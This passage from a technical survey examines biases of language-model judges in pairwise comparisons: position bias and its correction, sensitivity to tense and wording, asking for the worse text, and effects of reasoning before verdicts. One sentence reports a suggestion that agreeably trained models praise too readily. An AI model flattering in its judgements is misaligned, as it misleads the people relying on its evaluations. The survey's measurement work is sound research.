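| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.60 | X both times | 0.77 |

As in the simpler model of close pairs, the written verdicts agree only when the gap is larger than the bias, here $|d| > |b|$. The first two rows of the table show the same letters, but the judge has a preference in only one of them. An experimenter who has the probabilities can tell these cases apart, which is the best argument for treating flips as a correctable error instead of as evidence that the judge has no preference.

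### Estimating the bias from a few pairs

If a judge has roughly the same bias on every pair, we can estimate it by asking about a small sample of pairs in both orders, then ask about each remaining pair only once. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used this idea in a correction called PriDe. For a few questions, PriDe rearranges the options and averages the log-probability of each letter over the arrangements. The right answer appears under each letter equally often, so its influence cancels and only the preference for the letters (and the slots they occupy) remains. With two options, this average is the formula for $b$ above.

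Suppose the judge sees 50 of 1,000 pairs in both orders, and the average $b$ for those 50 is 0.8. For one of the other pairs, the judge chooses the first text with a probability of 0.62, which is a log-odds of 0.5. Subtracting the bias leaves −0.3, so the corrected choice is the second text, with a probability of 0.57. This takes 1,050 calls, compared with 2,000 if the judge saw every pair in both orders.

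Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that estimating the bias from 2% of the exam questions gave about the same result as using 20%. The correction mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of, and more of them changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Using an estimate from one exam subject also reduced the bias in others, but sometimes slightly lowered accuracy when the subjects were very different. They advise re-estimating the bias when the material changes.

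Even the sample doesn't strictly need swapped pairs. Suppose systems X, Y and Z have strengths $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. The log-odds of choosing the first text are $x-y+b$, $y-z+b$ and $z-x+b$. The strengths cancel when these are added, leaving $3b$, so $b$ can be estimated. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out which sets of comparisons make this possible. They also tested five order-sensitive judges on data in which only 5% of the pairs were swapped. Rankings that ignored the order became markedly worse, while those that included a $b$ for each judge stayed stable.

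### Why averaging probabilities understates the gap

Many experimenters present each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities. For the pair with $d = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, the average is 0.58, close to the unbiased 0.60. But with $b = 3$, the probabilities for X are 0.97 and 0.07, and their average is only 0.52, which still favors the better text but by much less than it should.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive how much of the gap is lost. Let $D$ be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good texts, minus the probability that it picks the second. For texts of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the gap in log-odds by

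$$1 - D^2$$

A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so only 36% of the gap remains. This matters little for a single judge and a single pair, because averaging doesn't change the winner. But when researchers combine several judges and give more weight to those that react strongly to quality, a judge with a large position bias looks unable to distinguish good texts from bad ones.

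They tested the formula on real judges by estimating each judge's position bias on one set of questions and using it to predict how much less sensitive to quality the judge would seem on other questions if the analysis ignored position. Across 15 judges, predictions and results had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. This is the strongest support so far for the idea that bias is a regular quantity one can subtract. They left out three of the 18 judges, including a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that chose the first text in more than 99% of swapped judgements. Correcting for its bias revealed no sensitivity to quality, since a correction can only uncover a preference the judge already has.

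Liu and colleagues then reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four collections. Adding one position term per judge reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%, far more than adding terms for length or model family. On answers from six chatbots in MT-Bench, accounting for position moved GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of Claude-v1, and the full ranking then matched the one from human votes. The other four chatbots kept their places, so the uncorrected ranking was already nearly right.

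### Estimating the bias from written verdicts

These methods are simplest when the model returns probabilities, but many commercial models return only text. For GPT-3.5, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling 100 answers to the same question and counting how often each letter was chosen. A share estimated from 100 answers has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and if all 100 are the same, the estimated log-odds are infinite. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that leaving out the chain of thought reduces the most extreme order effects.

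Graded verdicts are another substitute. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores "A much better" as +2, a tie as 0 and "B much better" as −2, and applies the same half-sum and half-difference. However, the scale stops at ±2. If the true preference is 2 and the bias is 1, the verdict with the better text first should be 3, but the judge can give at most 2. After the swap the verdict is −1, so the formulas give a preference of 1.5 and a bias of 0.5, both too small.

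*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) needs only the judge's written verdict of "A", "B" or "tie". One verdict carries little information about $b$, but $b$ can be estimated from many swapped pairs, because a judge with a strong bias will keep picking the same slot. BayesJudge starts by assuming that each judge's bias is probably moderate, and updates its estimate after every pair. It also allows for each human rater's characteristic mistakes.

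The table gives its results for three judges on news summaries from SummEval, converted to the $b$ used above (BayesJudge works with half this value). The last two columns are counts from a sample of 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | Estimated $b$ | Implied chance of choosing the first of two equal texts, ties aside | First summary chosen both times | Second summary chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
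| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 45% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 24% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1% | 1 | 794 |

The estimates and the counts show the same judges to be the most biased, but the exact size of the bias is less certain. In a simulation, BayesJudge estimated the bias of an unbiased judge at almost exactly zero, but it estimated the bias of a strongly biased judge at 2.8 when the true value was 4.0. Its starting assumption of moderate bias probably lowered the second estimate, and may also have lowered the estimate for Claude Haiku.

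Including the judge's bias also modestly improved predictions of new verdicts on SummEval. The probability that BayesJudge gave to the actual set of labels for a pair rose by a factor of about 1.14, compared with 1.7 in the simulation, where position was the main source of error by design.

### When one number per judge is not enough

GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second text when comparing these news summaries, but the first when comparing PRIMEAPE's chatbot answers. Subtracting the $b$ estimated on one test would therefore worsen the bias on the other.

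The direction of the bias can also vary between questions in the same test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly more than half. But order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29, which suggests that the bias favored the first answer on some questions and the second on others, and partly cancelled out in the total.

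A full order swap handles bias that varies from pair to pair better than PriDe does. The bias on a given pair, $b_i$, appears in both $L_1$ and $L_2$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. However, the swap requires a second call for every pair.

The swap fails when the bias depends on which text comes first. Suppose that an unusually polished continuation makes whatever follows it look clumsy, while a plain one has no such effect. The bias is then $b_1$ with the polished text first and $b_2$ with the plain text first, and half the difference gives

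$$\frac{L_1 - L_2}{2} = d + \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}$$

The estimate of quality includes the contrast effect. No one could detect this from the two answers, because any two numbers $L_1$ and $L_2$ fit some pair of values for $d$ and $b$ perfectly. Thurstone had the same worry about handwriting specimens. The tests by Liu and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because a constant bias for each judge predicted unseen verdicts well, but they compared chatbot answers, not continuations that differ mainly in style.

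### Biases that travel with the text

Even a perfect correction for position doesn't remove the judge's other biases. Suppose the judge favours long texts, and X is longer than Y by enough to add $\ell$ to the log-odds in X's favour. If $d$ is the judge's preference for X apart from length, then $L_1 = d + \ell + b$ and $L_2 = -d - \ell + b$, and half the difference is $d + \ell$. Swapping the order can't remove $\ell$ because X is the longer text in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows the same problem in an experiment with a judge that favours elaborate answers. A majority vote over both orders left the bias in place, while a model with a separate term for elaboration recovered the best systems.

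A term for length works only if the data contain long texts of different quality. If the better system always writes more, no number of comparisons can show whether the judge rewards quality or length.

Liu and colleagues give an example of this problem with model families. Suppose systems X and Y come from different families, and a judge from each family splits its votes evenly between them. The systems may be equally good and the judges fair. Or X may be better by one unit, while the judge from X's family underrates X by one unit and the judge from Y's family overrates Y by one unit. Both cases would produce the same votes. A judge from a third family would distinguish the two cases, provided it has no bias toward either system.

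Human judgements can settle some of these cases. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 model judges, removed each judge's position bias, and used a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the corrected results toward human preferences. The resulting rankings of 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena were close to those from separate human votes, even with few human comparisons. Without the model judges, they needed 800 human comparisons before the ranking calculation worked in every trial.

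### Telling the judge to ignore the order

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge in the prompt that the order is random and should not influence it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this, but the evidence that it works is poor. Wang, Li and colleagues measured large order effects in GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023 even though their prompt included a similar instruction. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, the unevenness across letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points on one exam and from 3.3 to 3.9 on another.

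The Collective Intelligence Project found that telling models to avoid position bias can create one. When the options were labelled (A) and (B), a prompt that told the models to "avoid any position biases" made them choose the second option more often, by over 5 percentage points. In one set-up that had been more balanced, they chose A only 26.6% of the time after the instruction was added. The same sentence had different effects with other labels. Padolsey doesn't explain the result. The models may be overcorrecting, since the instruction doesn't specify the direction of the bias and a judge that sees only one order can't work it out.

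Developers can also train the preference away. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes training that rewards a judge for giving the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The reward for correctness is essential because a judge that always picks the longer text gives the same verdict in both orders, even when the longer text is worse.

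An experimenter who adds a warning about order to the prompt should estimate $b$ again, because the warning may change even the sign of $b$.

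## Tense and wording, in the candidates and in the question

Rewording the candidates or the question may change the model's choice. Even the tense of a candidate's verbs can affect the choice, though whether tense should matter depends on the passage.

### When tense is a fault

Marta's story opens in the past tense:

> Fog had stopped the ferry, so Marta took a room above the harbour café.

These two continuations differ only in tense:

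> In the morning she asked the owner when the next boat would leave.

> In the morning she asks the owner when the next boat will leave.

Both candidates are correct English sentences, so they are equally fluent. But the second switches to the present tense for no reason, which makes it less coherent after this opening, so a judge of coherence should prefer the first.

Other openings leave the tense free, such as this one, which has no verb:

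> Fog over the harbour, no ferry, and a small room above the café.

"Marta asked the owner when the next boat would leave" and "Marta asks the owner when the next boat will leave" both follow naturally. A judge that nearly always chose the past-tense version here would have a bias, perhaps because past-tense stories are more familiar. Even a past-tense story can correctly switch to the present, as in "The café still stands on the quay", if the café is still there.

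### Damaging one quality at a time

To find out what a judge responds to, researchers can damage a text in one respect and see which scores fall. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) develops this method for automatic measures such as BLEU. It uses 34 templates for altering texts, most of which damage a single quality. One template damages fluency by turning "We play badminton every evening" into "We badminton every evening play". Others make harmless changes that should not affect the score, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty". The scores from the 25 measures often differed from people's judgments of how much harm a change had done.

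Hu, Gao and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They made 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases. One version has wrong verb forms, so "Josh wants to buy a tablet" becomes "Josh want to buying a tablet". Another uses the passive voice, changing "which brand he should choose" to "which brand should be chosen by him". A third inverts the word order, as in "Better than Apple are other brands". Others swap neighbouring words or put whole sentences in the wrong order.

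GPT-3.5 then scored every version from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The table shows how far the average score fell on four of them. Informativeness is how much of the required information the text contains.

| Change to the text | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Inverted word order | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
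| Wrong verb forms | 2.97 | 2.43 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Exchanged words | 3.36 | 2.97 | 1.74 | 0.85 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Wrong verb forms lowered the coherence score by almost a point, although they leave the links between sentences intact. Putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered it by only 0.15 points, although human annotators confirmed that this does damage the links. GPT-4 had the same problem, lowering its overall quality score by 2.20 points for wrong verb forms and by 0.21 for misplaced sentences.

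When a text contradicted its source, GPT-3.5's coherence score fell by 2.91 points, three times as much as it fell for wrong verbs. This is somewhat reassuring for judging continuations, where contradicting the passage is a serious fault.

These results don't directly measure the effect of tense. The example about Josh has seven wrong verb forms in three sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much a single error would lower the score. The wrong forms are also ungrammatical, whereas "she asks the owner" is grammatical on its own but doesn't fit its context. The models date from 2023, and they scored each text alone. A small penalty might matter more in a forced choice, where it can decide between candidates that are otherwise equal.

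In the experiment, the detailed definition of fluency lists tense errors among the faults to look for, and the detailed definition of coherence includes how events in different sentences relate in time. A judge that marks a text down on both qualities for a clash of tense may therefore be applying the definitions correctly.

### A test for tense

No published study seems to have isolated tense in a choice between two texts, but the experiment would be simple. An experimenter would write each passage in a past and a present version, and one continuation in the same two tenses, changing only the verbs. The present version of Marta's opening would be "Fog has stopped the ferry, so Marta takes a room above the harbour café." After each version of the passage, the judge would choose between the two continuations, once in each order, for a total of four calls per story.

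The table gives invented results for four judges, averaged over both orders.

| Past-tense candidate chosen after a past passage | Past-tense candidate chosen after a present passage | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | The choice follows the passage |
| 90% | 90% | The judge prefers the past tense regardless of the passage |
| 50% | 50% | Tense has no overall effect |
| 88% | 40% | The choice follows the passage, with a lean toward the past |

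A preference that follows the passage shows sensitivity to coherence, and one that ignores it shows bias. A judge can have both, as in the last row. Let $m$ be the advantage, in log-odds, of the tense that matches the passage, and let $t$ be the judge's preference for the past tense. Once the order swap has removed the position bias, the log-odds of choosing the past-tense candidate are

$$L_{\text{past}} = m + t, \qquad L_{\text{present}} = -m + t$$

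after a past and a present passage respectively. As in the correction for position bias, half the difference between them is $m$ and half the sum is $t$.

The shares in the last row correspond to log-odds of 2.0 and −0.4, so $m$ is 1.2 and $t$ is 0.8. If the tense bias is the same for every passage, this judge should choose the past-tense candidate about 69% of the time after an opening without a verb. A very different result would mean that the bias depends on the passage.

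The experiment also needs a control for harmless rewording. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes one for automatic measures of coherence, which subtracts a measure's response to a heavy but harmless paraphrase from its response to real damage. Here, the judge could choose between "when the next boat would leave" and "when the next boat would sail". The tense of the passage should not affect that choice. If it does, part of the judge's apparent sensitivity to tense has another cause.

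A judge could do well on this test just by matching verb endings, so it would help to add pairs in which the candidate with the right tense makes less sense. One such pair would set the present-tense question to the owner against "In the morning she stepped off the ferry, glad that the crossing had gone so smoothly," which has the right tense but contradicts the opening. Human readers should also check every pair, since converting a story into the present tense can make it awkward for other reasons.

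### Surface wording and recent judges

Small details of wording can appear in the reasons a model gives for its choice. In the gap-filling test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that "say" added needless hesitation to "the risk of, say, drug abuse". It still chose that sentence because the other one listed both alcoholism and excessive drinking, which it described as redundant.

Recent models can also react strongly to surface features. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a test on factual questions where two answers had the same content, but one displayed something like citations. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, while Claude and DeepSeek judges chose it about half the time. Extra length did not explain the whole effect. Judges that chose the answer with citations nearly always mentioned sources or citations in their reasons.

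Stories seldom contain citations, so the size of this effect doesn't apply to them. But the same experiment shows that the question can change how a judge treats such features. In another set of pairs, the answer with citations was the worse one, yet GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time. Prompts that warned against favouring citations reduced this to zero.

### The same question in other words

A paraphrase of the question, unlike such a warning, gives the judge nothing new to consider, so it should not change the judge's answer. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. They wrote five versions of the request for each of four tasks. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw an item under two of the five wordings.

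A judge may also give different answers to an identical prompt, so Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated prompts unchanged. They measured how often the two answers agreed, and how much lower the agreement was between different wordings. The table gives the average drop in agreement, leaving out cases where a judge's answers to the same prompt agreed less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
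|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, reduced to high or low | 2 | 7.4 points |
| Say whether a statement is true | 2 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two chatbot answers | 2 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 points |

Rewording changed about one in 22 choices between chatbot answers, beyond ordinary random variation. Judges differed a lot on this task. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.4 points, while Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1. The test included no OpenAI models.

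Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that a loss under 2 points would not matter in practice. After accounting for the similarity of models from the same company, they could be confident that the loss exceeded 2 points only for the coherence ratings and the true-or-false verdicts. The average losses on the two forced-choice tasks were also above 2 points, but with less certainty.

Most of the extra loss for coherence came from the five-point scale, where a slight change in judgment can turn a 3 into a 4. At temperature 0, such a change alters a forced choice only if it makes the other text the likelier answer. The results therefore don't show that choosing is four times as stable as rating.

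For a judge whose answers vary from one call to the next, the measure itself makes the effect look small. Suppose it chooses X with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Subtracting the agreement between wordings from the average agreement within each wording gives

$$\tfrac12\left[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\right] - \left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2$$

A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 is a substantial change in preference, but it lowers agreement by only 4 points. Nearly all the judges in the experiment ran at temperature 0, where this matters less.

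The chatbot pairs may also have been easier to judge than two drafts of the same passage. Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only pairs on which most human voters agreed, and the voters were unanimous on about three quarters of those. They cite a less reassuring experiment by Yagubyan, who repeated each comparison fifty times with two judges from one company. Switching between equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

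Longer definitions of a criterion may not make a judge more discriminating. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 gave much the same scores whether the prompt merely named a criterion or explained every point on the scale. It still penalised grammatical errors when the prompt left the criterion blank. The model seems to have applied a general standard of good writing that it already had, so careful instructions about coherence may change its scores less than an experimenter hopes.

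### Asking which text is worse

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, found that asking for the worse text gave different results from asking for the better one, though the two should agree in a strict forced choice. Three judges from 2024 compared 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A pair counted as correct only if the judge preferred the right answer in both orders.

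| Judge | Correct when asked for the better answer | Correct when asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

With 350 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain part of any one gain. But all three judges also improved by 0.7 to 6.0 points on 270 pairs from another source, and by 4.3 to 4.8 points with a much shorter prompt.

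Song and colleagues suggest that a judge can rule out an answer as soon as it finds one clear error, whereas choosing the better answer means comparing two plausible ones. They also suggest that models trained to be agreeable praise too readily. They say the gains were concentrated in mathematics and reasoning, where errors are easiest to identify. Gemini's results fit this, but GPT-4o did slightly worse in mathematics and gained most on knowledge questions.

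The results don't show that the judges became better at recognising quality. A judge that is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs and contradicts itself on 20 others would reach 66 just by settling on the right answer for six of those 20. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate greater consistency from better judgement. They also didn't test creative writing, where the weaker of two continuations may contain no definite error.

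### Contradictory answers to opposite questions

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, tested whether models answer opposite questions consistently. They gave models problems with four or five possible answers and asked which answers were correct, then separately which were incorrect. In one case, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number $n$ for which $101n^2$ is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It correctly chose 9, but when asked for the incorrect options, it named 9, 10 and 11.

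The second reply implies that 7 and 8 are correct. The measure of inconsistency compares this implied set with the set from the direct question. It is 0 if the sets are the same and 100 if they have nothing in common, as here. GPT-4 averaged 40 over three collections of problems, and Llama 3 8B averaged 80.

Ordinary paraphrases made little difference. On one collection, GPT-4 scored 38.7 with "correct" and "incorrect", and 38.8 and 37.2 with two other word pairs. The difficulty seems to be the negation. Across the six models, inconsistency correlated at 0.67 with errors on a separate test of negation, and reminding GPT-4 what "incorrect options" meant reduced its score. The weaker models' scores may exaggerate the problem, because empty or invalid replies also count as inconsistent.

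A choice between two continuations should cause less trouble. "Worse" contains no negation, and naming one text as worse settles which is better, whereas asking for the incorrect options leaves open how many to name. GPT-4 was also more consistent when it had fewer options. Even so, the higher accuracy that Song and colleagues found doesn't mean the two questions usually led to the same verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, so its result must have changed on at least 4.5% of pairs, and possibly on many more if some right verdicts became wrong.

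When Ahn and Yin accepted an answer only if GPT-4's responses to both questions supported it, accuracy on the three collections was 1 to 3 points higher than with a majority vote over repeated answers. The method didn't reliably help Llama 3. An experimenter comparing two continuations could likewise treat the pair as undecided if the judge picks the same text as both better and worse.

### Does rewording change the judgement or the position bias?

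A new wording may change a verdict by changing how the judge compares the candidates' quality, or by changing only its position bias. Suppose the judge's preference for X over Y, apart from position, is $d = 0.4$ in log-odds. Its bias toward the first slot is $b = 0.2$ under the first wording and $-0.8$ under the second. With X first, the log-odds of choosing X are 0.6 under the first wording and −0.4 under the second, so the verdict changes from X to Y. Averaging the log-odds of choosing X over both orders gives $d = 0.4$ under each wording, which shows that only the position bias changed.

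Asking for the worse text can also reveal what kind of position bias a judge has. It may think more highly of whatever comes first, by an amount $e$, or it may tend to name the first slot whatever the question is, by an amount $s$. Averaged over both orders, the log-odds of naming the first text are

$$e + s \ \text{ for "which is better?"}, \qquad -e + s \ \text{ for "which is worse?"}$$

Half the difference is $e$ and half the sum is $s$. In Mazur's benchmark, judges gave higher ratings to the first story, which suggests that $e$ is not zero.

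*Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* (Mercer, 2025) provides the best evidence that wording affects position bias. It is documentation for pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing, and reports tests of 15 model set-ups, each with five complete prompt templates. The judges compared all 190 pairs from 20 short texts in both orders and could not declare a tie. One template briefly asked for the better text, one described an assessment in steps, and one told the judge to shuffle the samples mentally. Another told the judge to look for faults and choose the text with the fewest or least severe.

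The published rates make it possible to work out how often each judge chose the same slot twice:

| Judge | Template | First text chosen both times | Second text chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mental shuffling | 24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assessment in steps | 2 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mental shuffling | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Looking for faults | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | Short request | 6 | 5 |
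| Kimi K2 | Looking for faults | 16 | 23 |
| Qwen3 235B | Mental shuffling | 1 | 26 |
| Qwen3 235B | Short request | 0 | 44 |

DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself about equally often with the two templates, but it favoured opposite slots. Asking Kimi K2 to look for faults raised its contradictions from 11 to 39. Gemini 3 Pro was most consistent with that same template, so no wording was best for every judge. The texts ranged from very simple to sophisticated, and most pairs were probably easier than a choice between two close drafts.

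All five templates told the judge in some way not to let the order influence it, but they differed in many other respects, so the results can't show which phrase caused a change. Mercer also doesn't report how often the templates led to different winners among the pairs that a judge decided consistently, which would show whether the templates also affected its judgments of quality.

Adding a criterion to the question can clearly change a judge's view of the texts. GPT-4 judged summaries differently once Rafailov and colleagues asked for concision. When a paraphrase keeps the criterion the same, position bias is the likelier explanation for changed verdicts on the evidence so far, but nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues have published their judges' verdicts for both orders and both wordings, so researchers could check how many of the verdicts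 that changed with the wording came from pairs on which the judge also chose a different text when the order changed.

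## Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Some experimenters ask the judge for a single letter. Others let it write an explanation first, or use a model that produces a long chain of thought before it answers. Reasoning can help the judge detect that a continuation contradicts the opening, but it can also lead to over-reasoning, which can take two forms.

A judge that reasons before its verdict can build an argument from a trivial difference. Given "when the next boat would leave" and "when the next boat would sail", it might write that ferries have engines and therefore don't sail, and reject the second even though it is good English.

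In the second case, the judge's first impression is correct, but its reasoning leads to a wrong verdict. For example, it could decide that Marta can step off the ferry after all, because the fog may have lifted overnight and she may have crossed before breakfast.

### GPT-4's reasons for its choices

Shen and colleagues published some of the explanations GPT-4 wrote in their gap-filling test. These explanations show the first form of over-reasoning, along with some good arguments.

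| What GPT-4 wrote | Is the reason sound? |
|---|---|
| "Say" adds needless hesitation to "the risk of, say, drug abuse" | No. "Say" means "for example" here and is ordinary English, if slightly informal. |
| A list with both alcoholism and excessive drinking is redundant | Partly. They are not the same thing, but a careful writer would probably not list both. |
| A walk of a few hours clashes with the sudden onset of an allergy | No. Nothing in the story says that the symptoms came on suddenly. |
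| Dinner and bed are unrelated to a day of olive picking | Hardly. The sun has just gone down, so they are a natural way to end the day. |
| "She was trying to beat a level" prepares for a later sentence about not beating it | Yes. The other version says only that she was having fun. |

GPT-4 also missed plain faults. It rejected the sentence with the redundant list, which begins "Depression, stress and stress", but did not mention the repeated word, so it probably made the right choice for a weaker reason than the repetition. In a longer comparison, about a pop song, it chose a text that names Michael Jackson twice in a row. It praised that text for correctly naming the director of the music video, although the two versions name different directors and the passage they share names neither.

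In one explanation, GPT-4 compared two versions of a paragraph from an article about a Japanese battleship. It argued that one version was "more grammatically correct" because of the data set's code for hyphens, which puts symbols around them, but both versions contain this code. It also praised that version's chronological order, although the paragraph jumps from the start of the war back to 1933.

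GPT-4 sometimes identified a small difference between two versions of a sentence but still called a tie. For example, one version said that a satellite "weighs" some 660 pounds, and the other said "weighed". GPT-4 described what each tense might imply but found too little context to choose between them.

Shen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their results, so they don't show how common over-reasoning was. The votes on the 100 stories give a rough idea. The two human readers cast 200 votes, of which 62 were ties. When one reader called a tie, the other named a winner in 30 of the 62 cases, while GPT-4 named one in 43. GPT-4's higher count fits over-reasoning, but a preference for one slot would have the same effect, because GPT-4 saw each pair in only one order.

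The explanations also do not prove what caused the choices. GPT-4 might have preferred the same sentence without writing an explanation, and the objection to "say" may not have affected its choice. The second form of over-reasoning is even harder to detect, because detecting it requires a verdict from both before and after the reasoning.

### How an explanation concentrates the probabilities

A judge that answers at once gives a probability to each letter. A judge that reasons first gives those probabilities only after it has written one particular argument $r$. Over all the arguments it might have written, its chance of choosing text X is

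$$P(X) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(X \mid r)$$

Suppose two texts are close in quality, and the judge writes an argument for X 60% of the time and an argument for Y 40% of the time. After the first argument it chooses X with probability 0.98, and after the second with probability 0.03. Its overall chance of choosing X is 0.60, but an experimenter who runs it once sees either 0.98 or 0.03, so the judge looks certain either way. The uncertainty is now in which argument the judge writes, and the experimenter would have to run it repeatedly to see that.

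*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* measured how a brief explanation before the verdict affects a judge's certainty by running four judges with and without one. For a choice between two letters, the spread of the verdict is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of either letter. On chatbot answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o's average spread was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. If all its verdicts had been equally uncertain, these spreads would correspond to probabilities of about 0.987 and more than 0.999 for the favoured letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent probabilities are 0.875 and 0.964.

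The study also measured how much the order of the answers changed GPT-4o's probability of choosing a given text, with 1 meaning a complete reversal.

| Pairs from | Average shift, with explanation | Average shift, without | Average squared shift, with explanation | Average squared shift, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |

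Squaring shrinks any shift between 0 and 1 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. With an explanation, the average shift and the average squared shift are almost equal, so nearly every shift must have been close to 0 or 1. On RewardBench, the order therefore completely reversed the verdict on about 9 pairs in 100 and hardly affected the rest. Without an explanation, the figures are the same as if 20 pairs in 100 had shifted by 0.43 each and the rest not at all.

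Leaving out the explanation therefore made position bias less extreme but did not reduce it on average, and on MT-Bench the average shift grew. Milder shifts mainly help an experimenter who keeps the probabilities and averages them over both orders.

### Why the same effect can raise or lower the flip rate

In the log-odds model of position bias, the judge chooses X with log-odds $d+b$ when X comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second, where $d$ is the quality gap and $b$ is the bias. If reasoning only makes the judge more certain, multiplying $d$ and $b$ by the same factor, then $d+b$ and $d-b$ keep their signs. A judge that always gives the likelier answer will therefore change its choice with the order on exactly the same pairs as before.

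But experimenters usually run reasoning models with some randomness, so a less likely answer can appear. Greater certainty then does change the flip rate. The table shows the effect of multiplying $d$ and $b$ by five.

| Gap $d$ | Bias $b$ | Chance of a flip before | Chance of a flip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 55% | 88% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 42% | 12% |

The judge now almost always follows the bias on the close pair, where the bias is larger than the gap, but picks the better text on the clearer pair. Reasoning could therefore make a judge more consistent on easy comparisons and less consistent on hard ones without improving its understanding of either. In practice, reasoning can also change $d$ or $b$ separately, for instance when the judge finds a real contradiction.

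### Small judges

Smaller judges depended more on the explanation. When they had to choose without writing one first, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost 3.5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy on the two collections, while GPT-4o gained 1.9 points on RewardBench and lost 1.4 on MT-Bench. Prometheus 2, a small model trained to evaluate other models, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below guessing. It reached 80.9%, still without an explanation, when it scored both answers in one reply instead of naming the better one. The researchers suggest that writing down two scores serves as a short reasoning step.

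*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters on a different task. Given a question and its reference answer, each model judged whether a student model's solution was correct. The judges either answered within 10 tokens or reasoned for up to 8,192, and 13 of them could do both.

On mathematics, eight of the thirteen models did better with a quick verdict, typically by 2 to 7 points on a given test. On general questions, eight did better after reasoning. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, "she" is the owner in "Marta thanked the owner because she had found her a room". Qwen3-4B judged 71.4% of the WinoGrande solutions correctly with a quick verdict and 94.6% after reasoning.

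Laddha and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of the tasks. A judge can check a mathematical answer by matching one number against another, so further reasoning mostly adds opportunities for error. In one of their side experiments, for example, telling Phi-4-mini to be a strict examiner lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points when it answered at once and by 11.9 points when it reasoned first. They think the instruction led it to doubt correct solutions, which would be over-reasoning of the second form.

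Keeping track of who "she" refers to also matters for coherence, so the pronoun result is encouraging for judges of continuations. But these judges were given the correct answer, so they did not strictly need to resolve the pronoun. The two prompts also differed in wording, since only the quick one told the judge to look at the final answer alone.

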